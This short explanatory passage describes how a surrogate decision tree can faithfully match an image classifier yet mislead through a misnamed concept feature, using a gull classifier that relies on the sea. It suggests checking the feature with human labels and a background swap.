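A surrogate tree can have high fidelity even if one of its features is misnamed. Suppose a classifier recognises gulls by the sea behind them, and the detector for "grey wings" also responds to the sea. A tree that splits on "grey wings" could match the classifier on every photograph, and readers would wrongly believe that the classifier relies on the bird. To catch this, an investigator can have people label a sample of photographs and compare their labels with the detector's. Replacing the sea with a field and querying the classifier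 again would show whether it relies on the sea.
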